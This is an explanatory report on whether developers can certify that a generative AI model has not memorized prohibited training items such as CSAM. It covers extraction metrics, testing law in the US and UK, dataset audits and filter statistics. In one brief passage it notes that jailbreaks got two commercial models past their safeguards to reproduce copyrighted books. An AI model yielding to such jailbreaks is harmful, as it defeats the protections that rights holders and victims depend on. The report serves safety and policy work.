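# Certifying that an AI model has not memorized prohibited training items

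## What counts as a copy of a training item inside a model?

Generative AI models are trained to produce text and images on very large datasets, which developers mostly collect from the web automatically and with little cleaning. These datasets can contain items that almost nobody may lawfully hold. The main example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which has appeared in datasets behind popular models, and classified documents are another. A *prohibited item* is a specific file or text that the developer may not lawfully or safely hold and that may have entered the training data.

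Trained models sometimes reproduce individual training items, word for word or almost pixel for pixel. A developer who learns that the training data may have included prohibited items can delete the data, but that does not change the model already trained on it. A regulator or customer may then want assurance that the model contains no copy that anyone could extract.

The obvious test compares the model with the item. For a text, the tester supplies the opening lines and checks whether the model continues with the rest. For a picture, the tester generates images and measures how close any of them comes to the original. Both tests need the original, and here the tester may not hold it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the problem for CSAM: developers generally cannot lawfully access it, train on it or generate it, and no standard evaluation dataset of it exists.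 Statistical tests for whether an image was in the training data run into the same obstacle. As Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, observe, such tests presuppose that the tester knows which image to look for. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.)

### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the developer runs many passages through the model, adjusting the weights slightly each time so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token in the passage. The weights don't change after training ends.

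*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a law review article on copyright, explains that a model's weights encode information about the training data, but that even the people who build a model typically cannot say which weights encode a given text. The data in a zip file of an image map one-to-one onto that image, as Mai and colleagues note, whereas weights encode a function learned from the training data as a whole. Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions on whether weights can contain a copy in the legal sense.

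To generate text, the model takes a prompt and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Most other rules involve a random draw, so the output varies between runs even though the weights don't change.

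These next-token probabilities give a precise measure of how readily a model produces a particular passage. The *generation probability* of a sequence is the probability that the model, given a stated prompt and sampling rule, outputs exactly that sequence. For a continuation of k tokens it is a product:

P(y₁ … yₖ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "She poured the tea into the" and the continuation is "cup and sat". If the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.6, then "and" 0.5, and then "sat" 0.1, the generation probability is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, so about three runs in a hundred will produce those words.

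A passage's generation probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a model assigning 90% probability to every token in a passage would generate a 50-token passage with a probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token passage with a probability of about 0.0027%. At 50% per token, which is still good prediction, the probability for 50 tokens is roughly one in 10¹⁵. A model that produces a given 50-token passage once in a thousand tries must therefore assign each token a probability of about 87% on average. Some passages are far more likely than that. One model in the study had a 35% probability of generating a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so it would produce the quotation in fewer than three attempts on average.

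Calculating the figure takes one pass of the passage through the model and no sampling. But it requires the passage itself, which a developer worried about prohibited items does not have.

### Member, memorized, extractable

A *member* is an item that was in the training data, either exactly or as a near-duplicate. Any other item is a *non-member*. Near-duplicates count because a model that trained on a text with one comma changed has, for practical purposes, trained on the text. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines membership using a measure of difference, such as the number of token edits, and a tolerance. A sequence is a member if any training sequence of the same length is within that tolerance of it.

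The size of the unit also matters. The same study used a recent novel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, as an example of text published after a model's training ended. It found that parts of the novel were still in the training data, because the novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Similarly, a classified report could be absent from the training data while a newspaper's quotations from it were present.

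Memorization is harder to define, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten definitions in use. Some require the model to reproduce a training text exactly from its opening words, others accept an approximate match, and others compare models that did and did not train on the text. A high generation probability alone does not show memorization. In an example from *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026), a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The full sentence may be in the training data, but the name is a stock placeholder and would be a likely completion anyway. The paper reports that between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would have labeled memorized had continuations that were common rather than tied to their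 own openings.

In principle, the cleanest remedy is a counterfactual test, which trains the model once with the item and once without it and measures how much better the first model predicts the item. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard of the same type, under which memorization begins only once the model predicts the string better than it ever could by learning the language from other strings. Both definitions capture the right property, but they require retraining, which is infeasible for a large model and thousands of items. Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 extra training runs to measure 50 short sequences in a small model.

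A workable definition keeps the idea but does not require retraining. A training item is *memorized* if the model gives it a higher generation probability than general predictability explains. To find out what predictability explains, a tester scores *matched controls*, which are items outside the training data chosen to resemble the item in source, format and length. Because the model was not trained on the controls, their probabilities cannot be due to memorization.

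An item is *extractable* if the model has memorized it and a stated procedure almost certainly reproduces it within a stated number of queries. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Many training items are not memorized. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained on a corpus of pirated books that includes both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper report that the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* from a short piece of its opening. The same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, with openings of several lengths, produced plausible prose that did not follow the book. The model may still have memorized the text in some less accessible way, so comparing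 probabilities gives better evidence. Cooper and colleagues scored every 50-token stretch of a third book in the corpus, *Killer Instinct*, against a later book by the same author. Only one stretch scored higher than the later book's own prose.

The definitions also leave out facts that a model learns about a text without holding a copy of it. The model that produced the *Sandman Slim* output held no copy of the book's text, but it named the narrator, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The copy is the natural concern with CSAM, but with a classified document the facts may be what needed protecting, and a finding that the model has not memorized the text would not cover them.

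Memorized items can also be impractical to extract. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of the text was memorized when judged against matched controls, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries. The gap is wide because text can count as memorized even when the model is extremely unlikely to generate it. Across the four books they tested, the most probable passage of control text had a generation probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability just above 10⁻²¹ would therefore be more probable than any of the control text, but a tester making a thousand queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

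That figure assumes plain repeated sampling. Other ways of searching a model's outputs sometimes recover a sequence that sampling would almost never produce, so the definition of extractable has to name the procedure. Lemley and Cooper note that new methods keep revealing memorized material that older ones missed, and conclude that it is hard to say with confidence that a model has not memorized a particular item.

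### Copies in image models

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Exact match is a poor standard for images because two pictures can differ in every pixel and still look identical. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses closeness instead. Under its definition, a training image x is extractable if some efficient procedure that does not receive x as an input outputs an image x̂ such that ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ, where ℓ is a measure of distance and δ is the largest distance that still counts as a copy. Checking whether an output meets this standard requires the original image.

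The distance ℓ was mostly the average difference between corresponding pixels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced one picture from a woman's name that was 0.031 from a photograph of her in the training data, and the two look nearly the same. A picture generated from a request for a photograph of Barack Obama was instantly recognizable, but it was more than 0.3 from every training image, so by this definition it was not a copy.

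Both ℓ and δ are choices, and other researchers choose differently. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses a similarity score built for copy detection, and counts a prompt as memorized if at least one of 20 generated images scores above 0.7 against the training image paired with that prompt. The prompts it uses come classified by type of match. Some outputs reproduce the image that originally accompanied the prompt, some reproduce a different training image, and some keep only the layout of a training image and change its colors and textures. Whether the last type counts as a copy depends on why one is asking.

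A threshold also needs a baseline, as with text, and a poor one can produce many false positives. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) tested whether a model's outputs for a given image were closer to that image than to randomly chosen ones. The test flagged 596 of 2,365 control images that the model had not memorized. Even without memorization, a picture generated from a caption tends to resemble the image that carried the caption more than it resembles a random image. The controls therefore have to be images with their own captions and pictures generated from those captions.

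Image models, too, can train on an item without memorizing it, so membership does not imply memorization. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on sets of different sizes and drew 500 samples from each. The model trained on 100 images produced 483 near-copies. With 500 training images the count fell to 103, with 1,000 it was 2 in one run and 6 in another, and with 50,000 there were none. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compares 94 memorized images with 94 controls that were also in the training data, so that only the degree of memorization differs.

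### Four negative claims

A developer who says that a model is free of a prohibited item could mean any of four things:

1. *Absence*: neither the item nor a near-duplicate of it was in the training data.
2. *Non-memorization*: the model gives the item no higher generation probability than general predictability explains.
3. *Non-extractability*: a stated procedure will not reproduce the item within a stated number of queries.
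4. *Incapability*: the model cannot produce new material of the same kind.

A model cannot memorize an item it never trained on, and an item it has not memorized cannot be extracted from it. But a model can train on an item without memorizing it, and can memorize an item that cannot be extracted, as *Killer Instinct* and *The Da Vinci Code* show.

The definition of extractable requires near-certain reproduction, so a passage can fail to meet it and still be likely to appear. For example, a passage with a generation probability of one in 100,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 queries. That is below a 95% standard, so the passage does not count as extractable, but no one would accept it as safe. A useful certificate of non-extractability would have to put a low upper bound on the chance of reproduction within the query budget.

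Incapability is a separate claim from the absence of copies. A model can generate kinds of material that its training data never contained by combining harmless concepts that it learned separately, as Kale and colleagues demonstrate with pictures of blond people wearing eyeglasses. Proof that a model holds no copy of any prohibited image would therefore not show that it cannot generate CSAM. A lack of new material is also no evidence that a model holds no copies, since the diffusion model trained on 100 images produced little except copies. The two claims also concern different harms. A stored copy is a record of the abuse of a particular child, and reproducing it circulates that record again. The capacity to make new material is a danger whether or not the model has memorized anything, and developers address it with other tools, such as filters on what users may request.

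Whether a model's weights hold a reproducible copy of a training item is a question about non-memorization and non-extractability, and is separate from incapability. Absence is also relevant, because a developer who could prove that the item was absent from the training data would not need to test the weights.

### One item in hand, or a class of items unseen

The *false-positive rate* of a test for membership or memorization is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Its *power*, or true-positive rate, is the share of true cases that it detects. Cooper and colleagues gave a model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data. They estimate that the check has a false-positive rate of 1.84% on passages the model never trained on, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was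 text the model could have predicted without training on it.

Research on extraction has mostly supported claims that a model has memorized a text, in privacy studies and copyright suits. Such claims need a low false-positive rate, so researchers deliberately accept more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms. Certifying that a model has not memorized prohibited items instead requires high power, and so accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases, because a test that misses most true cases will usually find nothing whatever the model contains.

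If a model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 100,000 queries recover 12.3% of the text, then extraction has a power of about 18% as a test for memorization. The true figure may be lower, since 68.5% is a minimum. If an item has a 10% chance of being memorized before any test is run, a clean result from a test with 18% power and no false positives lowers that chance only to about 8.4%. With 99% power, it would fall to about 0.1%.

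All of this assumes that the tester has a specific item to score. A developer worried about prohibited items usually has to make a claim about every such item that may have been in the data, and most of those items are unidentified. Testers cannot calculate the generation probability of a text they have not seen, and results for other items are a poor substitute because memorization varies so much from one item to the next. Mai and colleagues note that researchers in the Stable Diffusion experiments found 109 near-copies after trying 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images. A tester cannot tell from that rate, about 0.03%, whether a given photograph is among the 109.

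Errors also accumulate over a class. Suppose a model has memorized 100 prohibited items, and a test detects each with 99% power, independently of the others. The chance that the test misses at least one is 63%, and a single miss makes the claim false. False alarms accumulate too. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a tester who checks 10,000 non-members should expect 100 flags. Cooper and colleagues prove a guarantee for their test, but it covers each candidate separately, and they state that it does not by itself limit the errors across many candidates tested together.

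Matched controls must be items that were not in the training data but resemble the tested item in every respect that affects its score. A tester who has never seen the tested item cannot directly check this resemblance.

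## What may a tester lawfully hold, and what would a regulator accept?

Scoring an item against a model requires having the item, and comparing the score with matched controls requires having other items like it. For CSAM, criminal law decides who may have either. Kale and colleagues set out the position in the United States for four groups:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
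|---|---|---|---|---|
| May access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| May obtain hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| May generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

A company can recognize a known image without holding it by using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The law allows reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, to hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM) so that they can handle reports, help to get it taken down and support investigations. The exceptions for developers are narrow. In some cases they may compute embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize an image, from CSAM detected on their own platforms and use these to train a detector. For direct access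 they need a partnership with a hotline or the police.

Each way of testing for memorization depends on a different row of the table. Scoring an item requires access to it, the counterfactual test requires training on it, and an extraction test requires permission to generate, since it succeeds only by producing the image. A developer has the model and the computers but may not do any of this with a real item. A hotline has the items but may not generate, and Kale and colleagues conclude that hotlines cannot directly assess whether a generative model can produce CSAM. Only law enforcement is permitted to do everything, but police forces might lack the budget or the technical staff. A hotline might be able to score stored images, since scoring produces no new image, but the table has no row for scoring.

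A tester also needs controls. The best controls for a prohibited photograph would be other prohibited photographs that the model never trained on, because ordinary photographs differ from it in ways that could affect the score. The tester therefore needs lawful access to a whole collection of them, and good reason to believe that part of the collection was missing from the training data.

### Red teaming and dataset audits

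Developers usually look for dangerous behavior by red teaming, in which testers write prompts to elicit harmful output and the developer fixes what they find. A red team that gets a model to produce malicious code can keep the code, study it and rerun the same prompts after each fix, but getting a model to produce CSAM even once would be a crime. Kale and colleagues report that prompting a model directly for such material is illegal in the United States, and that developers either test proxy concepts, which are lawful substitutes for the unlawful subject, or avoid testing altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the methods available to most companies as indirect and imperfect. A well-chosen proxy can indicate whether a model combines concepts it learned separately, but not whether it memorized a particular photograph.

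Auditing the dataset raises similar problems. Auditors can estimate how much of most kinds of content a dataset contains by viewing a random sample, but for CSAM they have to rely on hash matching, which finds only known files, and on classifiers, which make mistakes. People who check the flagged images risk trauma. US law requires companies to report and retain the CSAM they find, but they cannot use the retained files as a test set, because the general bans on access and training still apply. After an audit, a developer may know that the data contained, say, 40 known images and still have no lawful way to check the model for any of them.

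Some of these obstacles also apply to intimate images of adults. According to Mai and colleagues, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute such images without the consent of the person shown, but not to create or possess them, although some states go further. Under federal law, a tester in the United States could therefore hold the original and compare a model's outputs with it, and the person shown could often supply it. But Mai and colleagues warn that sampling from a suspect model may create new intimate images of the victim, and the tester still has to know which image or person to look for. The same difficulties arise with any unidentified item whose reproduction does harm.

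Bans on holding the original are less common, but they can cover text as well as pictures. In Britain, section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offense to possess an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A language model could memorize such a text, and its developer could not lawfully keep a copy to check.

### The British testing defense

British developers have faced the same problem. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI could produce CSAM, or at significant legal risk if they tried. They could not identify failed safeguards or verify that a fix had worked.

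Parliament responded in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111, in force since June 29, 2026, lets ministers make regulations that give a defense to people whom the Secretary of State has authorized to carry out "technology testing activities". Section 112 lists the offenses that the defense can cover, including the main offenses concerning indecent photographs of children, possession of abuse manuals, possession of extreme pornography, and several offenses concerning intimate images of adults.

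Under Section 111, a tester has a defense only once Parliament has approved draft regulations, the regulations have been made, and the Secretary of State has authorized that tester. Mai and colleagues describe the defense as commenced "but not yet operational". The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, make breaching them a crime punishable by a fine, and charge fees. In its announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers and promised an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. AISI expects the government to authorize only a small number of organizations.

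If the Internet Watch Foundation were authorized, one organization would have both the items and the permission to generate, a combination that only law enforcement has in the United States. It is less clear whether the permission would cover tests of memorization. The Act defines technology testing as investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether someone could use it to create such material. This wording concerns what a model can produce, so it probably covers an extraction test, since a reproduced image is still an image that the model produced. Scoring a known photograph to find out whether the model trained on it does not test what the model can produce, so a cautious tester would want the regulations to mention it expressly.

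Permission to test what a model can produce may also be insufficient to establish whether it has memorized prohibited images. If the model produces an illegal image, the tester needs the original, or at least a hash of it, to tell a copy from a new image. If the model produces no illegal images, this supports the claim that it cannot produce them from the prompts tried, but it is weak evidence that the model has not memorized any.

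### Offenses that apply to the model itself

Section 72 of the same Act creates an offense in England and Wales that applies directly to models, and neighboring sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The offense covers making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so a file of weights can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 255 lets the Secretary of State decide when section 72 takes effect, and the official text as of August 2026 still marked it as prospective (not yet in force).

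A general-purpose model that has memorized a prohibited photograph would probably fall outside this offense, which depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the model. Mai and colleagues likewise read the offense as depending on intention rather than capability. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offense will not criminalize AI developers and targets offenders who optimize models to create CSAM. A developer should therefore not need a certificate of non-memorization to avoid liability under section 72. A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator also has a defense if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

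State of mind is also central in German law. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes scenarios in which a user generates CSAM with someone else's model. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars led the analysis. The user is the main offender, but the researcher, independent developer or company head responsible for the model may be liable for supporting the offense if prosecutors can establish intent. The model's purpose and the quality of its content moderation affect the assessment. It seems to follow that a record of careful testing could help a developer rebut intent, and that ignoring a bad test result could help prosecutors establish it, though neither would settle whether the weights contain a copy.

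### Do weights contain a copy?

Possessing a model that has memorized CSAM could be a crime even if nobody ever generates an image with it. US Department of Justice guidance counts "data that can be converted into a visual image" as CSAM, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has a similar rule. These rules are meant to stop offenders from escaping the law by storing pictures in another format. Mai and colleagues point out that if model weights count as convertible data, existing image offenses could apply to models directly. Anyone who had downloaded the model would then arguably possess the image. Mai and colleagues consider it unclear whether memorization is enough to make an image recoverable in the sense these offenses require.

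Copyright courts have come closer to deciding the point. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, in November 2025, a regional court in Munich found that ChatGPT itself contained a copy of song lyrics it had reproduced in its outputs. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images. Both were first-instance rulings, and they conflict less directly than they seem to, because the courts applied different national laws to different kinds of model.

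US courts have not yet ruled on the question. Lemley and Cooper recount that courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on, a claim that does not depend on memorization. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights to be a fixed copy, because the weights are fixed in a tangible medium.

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the US cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) If the weights contain a copy, making the model and each download of it infringe unless fair use excuses the copying, even if no one ever asks for the text. If the weights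 don't contain a copy, the output may infringe, but the model probably doesn't.

Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt and the tester's prior knowledge to be evidence of a copy in the model. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which may carry information about what the person saw but yields a recognizable picture only after a further step infers one from the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction has no separate reconstruction system, because the model under test generates the text itself, and that a properly validated procedure rules out the prompt as the source. They argue that training has already determined whether the memorized text is in the model, so the prompt affects only whether anyone can observe it.

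Their reply is convincing for long passages, since a few words of prompt cannot supply the pages that follow. But it creates a problem for the functional approach they expect courts to take. If memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it, ease of extraction measures only how accessible a copy is, and a model could pass the legal test while still containing one.

### What carries over to prohibited items

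A regulator could borrow part of the functional approach by asking what procedure recovers the item, how often it succeeds and how much effort it takes. It would not have to decide whether weights resemble a zip file or a human memory.

The threshold is harder to adopt from copyright law, because whether extraction is "straightforward" depends on who is attempting it. Lemley and Cooper cite experiments in which Ahmed and colleagues extracted copyrighted books from four commercial AI systems. Two of the systems, ChatGPT 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the text only after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. A copyright court might reasonably decide that a novel is hard to extract if it takes a jailbreak, since most readers would buy the book instead. Offenders seeking CSAM are more persistent, and Kale and colleagues describe them as collaborating to defeat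 safeguards. A regulator should therefore assume a determined attacker. If the developer has released the weights, the regulator should also assume that the attacker has a copy of them and unlimited time.

Certification also shifts the burden of proof. In a copyright suit, the claimant has the work and must show that the model reproduces it. If the claimant fails, the claim is lost, and nobody has to prove that the model is clean. A developer who certifies a model must prove that it has not memorized the work, without having a copy to test against.

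Criminal enforcement, like copyright litigation, needs a test with few false positives. Mai and colleagues note that using membership inference to enforce the law would require high confidence at very low false-positive rates, which existing methods do not consistently deliver. That requirement is right when the result may send someone to prison, but a regulator should not apply it to certification, which instead needs high power, meaning a high probability of detecting memorized items when they are present.

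An inexact copy can still infringe copyright, and similarly, a slightly altered copy of an abuse photograph is still an image of that child. A certificate that covered only exact copies would therefore be of little use. However, CSAM law has no counterpart to fair use, so a developer could not use that defense to excuse a model that reproduced CSAM.

American law is also clearer about copies than about some newly generated images. As Mai and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that free-speech protection covers wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded with a narrower ban the following year. Whether an image is obscene still depends partly on community standards, but a court would not need to decide that for a recognizable reproduction of a real abuse photograph, because it depicts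 an actual child.

### Effort or guarantee

Lawmakers already accept less than proof of absence from online platforms. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, services must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content, and reasonable steps to take it down once they know of it. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid removal request and requires reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. These are duties of effort, so a platform that used good tools may have complied even if it missed an image.

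A developer could meet a comparable standard for a model by filtering the training data against hash lists, keeping records of the filtering, and running whatever tests the law allows. Kale and colleagues go further and call for formal guarantees about what a model can generate. They argue that child safety demands strong guarantees because the output is illegal in itself and can harm specific children. They also treat it as an open question whether removing, say, 99.9% of the CSAM from a dataset would prevent a model from learning to generate it.

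The case for a guarantee about stored copies is strongest when the developer plans to release the weights. A developer who discovers that a published model has memorized a missed image can withdraw the official download but cannot recall the copies other people already have, whereas a platform that discovers such an image can delete it the same day. A duty of effort that is adequate for a hosted service, where the developer can still replace the model or block its outputs, may therefore be too weak for an open release. Section 111 does not settle this, because it sets no pass mark for the tests it would permit.

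## How many prohibited items remain after filtering?

Developers who want to keep prohibited items out of a model usually screen the data before training. Filters miss some items, so a developer who relies on one to claim that the items are absent has to estimate how many remain.

### Hash lists and classifiers

Hash matching comes in two forms. An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every bit of a file. Identical files have the same hash, but resizing a picture gives it an unrelated hash. Exact matching therefore finds identical copies of a listed file and almost never flags anything else.

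A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets a similar hash. The software declares a match when two hashes differ by less than a set threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works this way. It compares an image's hash with databases kept by the nonprofits that handle reports of abuse, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains.

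Both forms need a list, so neither can find a photograph that no hotline or police force has come across.

Machine-learning classifiers can find unlisted images by estimating from an image's content whether it belongs to a prohibited class, but they miss some images and wrongly flag others. A nearest-neighbor search starts from a confirmed image and looks for others in the dataset with similar embeddings, which can lead to unlisted photographs of the same victim.

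### The LAION-5B dataset

The best-known audit of this kind examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. The nonprofit LAION compiled the dataset and filtered it for illegal content before release, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset with perceptual hashes, exact hashes, nearest-neighbor queries and classifiers. He found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with new candidates that outside bodies then verified. The Stanford researchers did not view any of the material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline, confirmed matches where it could.

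404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. It also quotes the Stanford report, which describes its own count as "inherently a significant undercount", because the hash lists were incomplete and many links had stopped working. Thiel told 404 Media that he had focused on links that LAION's safety classifier had marked as unsafe, so the search could easily have missed an image on the hash lists that the classifier had not marked.

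LAION withdrew the dataset and cleaned it. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) describes comparing the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, plus a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. (Cryptographic methods can go further and hide the list from the developer as well.)

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM in the original dataset, and says the result refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only images that the partner organizations knew of by July 2024, and the matching used exact hashes, which could have missed altered copies. LAION also argues that more than half of the matched links were probably dead by the time of the Stanford report. This is reassuring for someone who downloads the dataset today, but an earlier model may have been trained on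 the images while the links still worked.

The result for one dataset is also a poor guide to another. In LAION, about one link in 2.6 million was a match. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The audit found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that were known or suspected abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors. The Centre says it did not search for abuse material it did not already know about.

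### What Amazon's figures measure

Amazon has published the most detailed figures from a developer's own filter. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items before training its models. The scan flagged 1,098,047 items as possible child sexual abuse material, and Amazon removed them all from the training data and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports (99.60%) as false positives.

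The *precision* of a filter is the share of its flags that are correct. Here it is

4,376 / 1,098,047 ≈ 0.40%,

or about one correct flag in 251. The 99.60% is the share of flags that were wrong, which is different from the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the filter flags. If Amazon scanned two billion items, its false-positive rate was only about 0.055%, and if it scanned more, the rate was lower still. The precision is poor because CSAM is so rare in the data that even a tiny error rate on harmless images produces far more false flags than correct ones.

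Amazon chose to accept these errors. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Amazon uses an "over-inclusive threshold" that yields many false positives. This is sensible for cleaning training data, because losing a million harmless images out of billions affects a model very little, while missing a prohibited one defeats the purpose. The false positives harmed NCMEC, which received the reports without the files or their hashes and, according to Pfefferkorn, learned of the problem only in January 2026.

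A certificate of absence depends on the filter's power, the share of the CSAM in the data that it caught. To calculate this, Amazon would need to know how many items the scan missed. The published counts are compatible with any answer:

| CSAM items missed | CSAM items in the data | Power | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,376 | 100% | 0.40% |
| 4,376 | 8,752 | 50% | 0.40% |
| 40,000 | 44,376 | 9.9% | 0.40% |

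Precision is the same in every row because it depends only on the flagged items, so neither a low nor a high figure shows how well the filter worked.

The loose threshold gives some reason to expect the scan to detect altered copies of listed images well, but it helps much less with unlisted images. Amazon (2026) wrote in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that it scans for "known CSAM", so an unlisted photograph would be flagged only if it resembled a listed one.

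Amazon also told the senator that it had added filtering steps that substantially reduce false positives, but it did not say how they affect missed items. If Amazon uses the new steps only to choose which flags to report, the training data is unaffected. If it also uses them to choose which images to remove, any flagged prohibited image that is wrongly cleared stays in the training data. A developer under pressure to send better reports could therefore end up with a filter that misses more prohibited images, even as its published precision improves.

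### Estimating what two filters missed

Inspecting a random sample of what a filter passed is the direct way to find out what it missed. For CSAM, this would be impractical even without the legal obstacles. At LAION's rate of one match in 2.6 million links, reviewers would have to look at about 7.8 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one match. They would have to look at even more after filtering, because the remaining items would be rarer.

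Capture-recapture gets an estimate from the overlap between two filters. Ecologists use the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For training data, suppose that one filter finds n₁ confirmed items, a second filter finds n₂, and m items appear in both sets. If the filters work independently, the second should find the same share of the first filter's items as it finds of all N items in the data:

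m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Say the first filter found 4,000 items and the second found 3,000, with 2,400 in common. The second filter found 60% of the items the first one found. If it also found 60% of all the items, there are about 3,000 / 0.6 = 5,000 in total. Together the filters found 4,000 + 3,000 − 2,400 = 4,600 different items, so both missed about 400. Chance variation makes this estimate uncertain by only about 57 items either way, at 95% confidence.

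Both counts must include only confirmed items. Counting Amazon's million false positives would make the formula's result meaningless. Confirming the flags from two filters means more work for the people allowed to view them. The analyst also has to recognize when both filters have found the same image.

Independence is harder to achieve. Two filters built from the same hash list tend to find the same images and miss the same images. The overlap m is then too large, which makes the estimate of N too low. Suppose the data contains 10,000 prohibited images and only half of them are on the list. The first filter finds 80% of the listed images and the second finds 60%, independently, and neither finds any unlisted ones. The counts are again 4,000 and 3,000, with 2,400 in common, so the formula again gives 5,000 in all and 400 missed. The filters have missed 5,400, but the developer could not detect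 the error from the counts.

LAION's figures allow a rough calculation. The Canadian Centre's list matched 1,129 links, Thiel's matched 1,714 and the Internet Watch Foundation's matched 18, and the three together covered 2,236 different links. The first two lists must therefore have shared between 607 and 625 links, depending on how many of the 18 were also on one of them. The formula gives a total of 3,100 to 3,200 links, already well above the supposed upper bound of 2,236. That would mean the lists missed roughly 900 links.

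The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The matches were only suspected CSAM, and some may have been harmless. But LAION says the Stanford report used the same information from the Canadian Centre, so the lists were not independent and the total is probably too low. The estimate also leaves out images that none of the organizations knew about.

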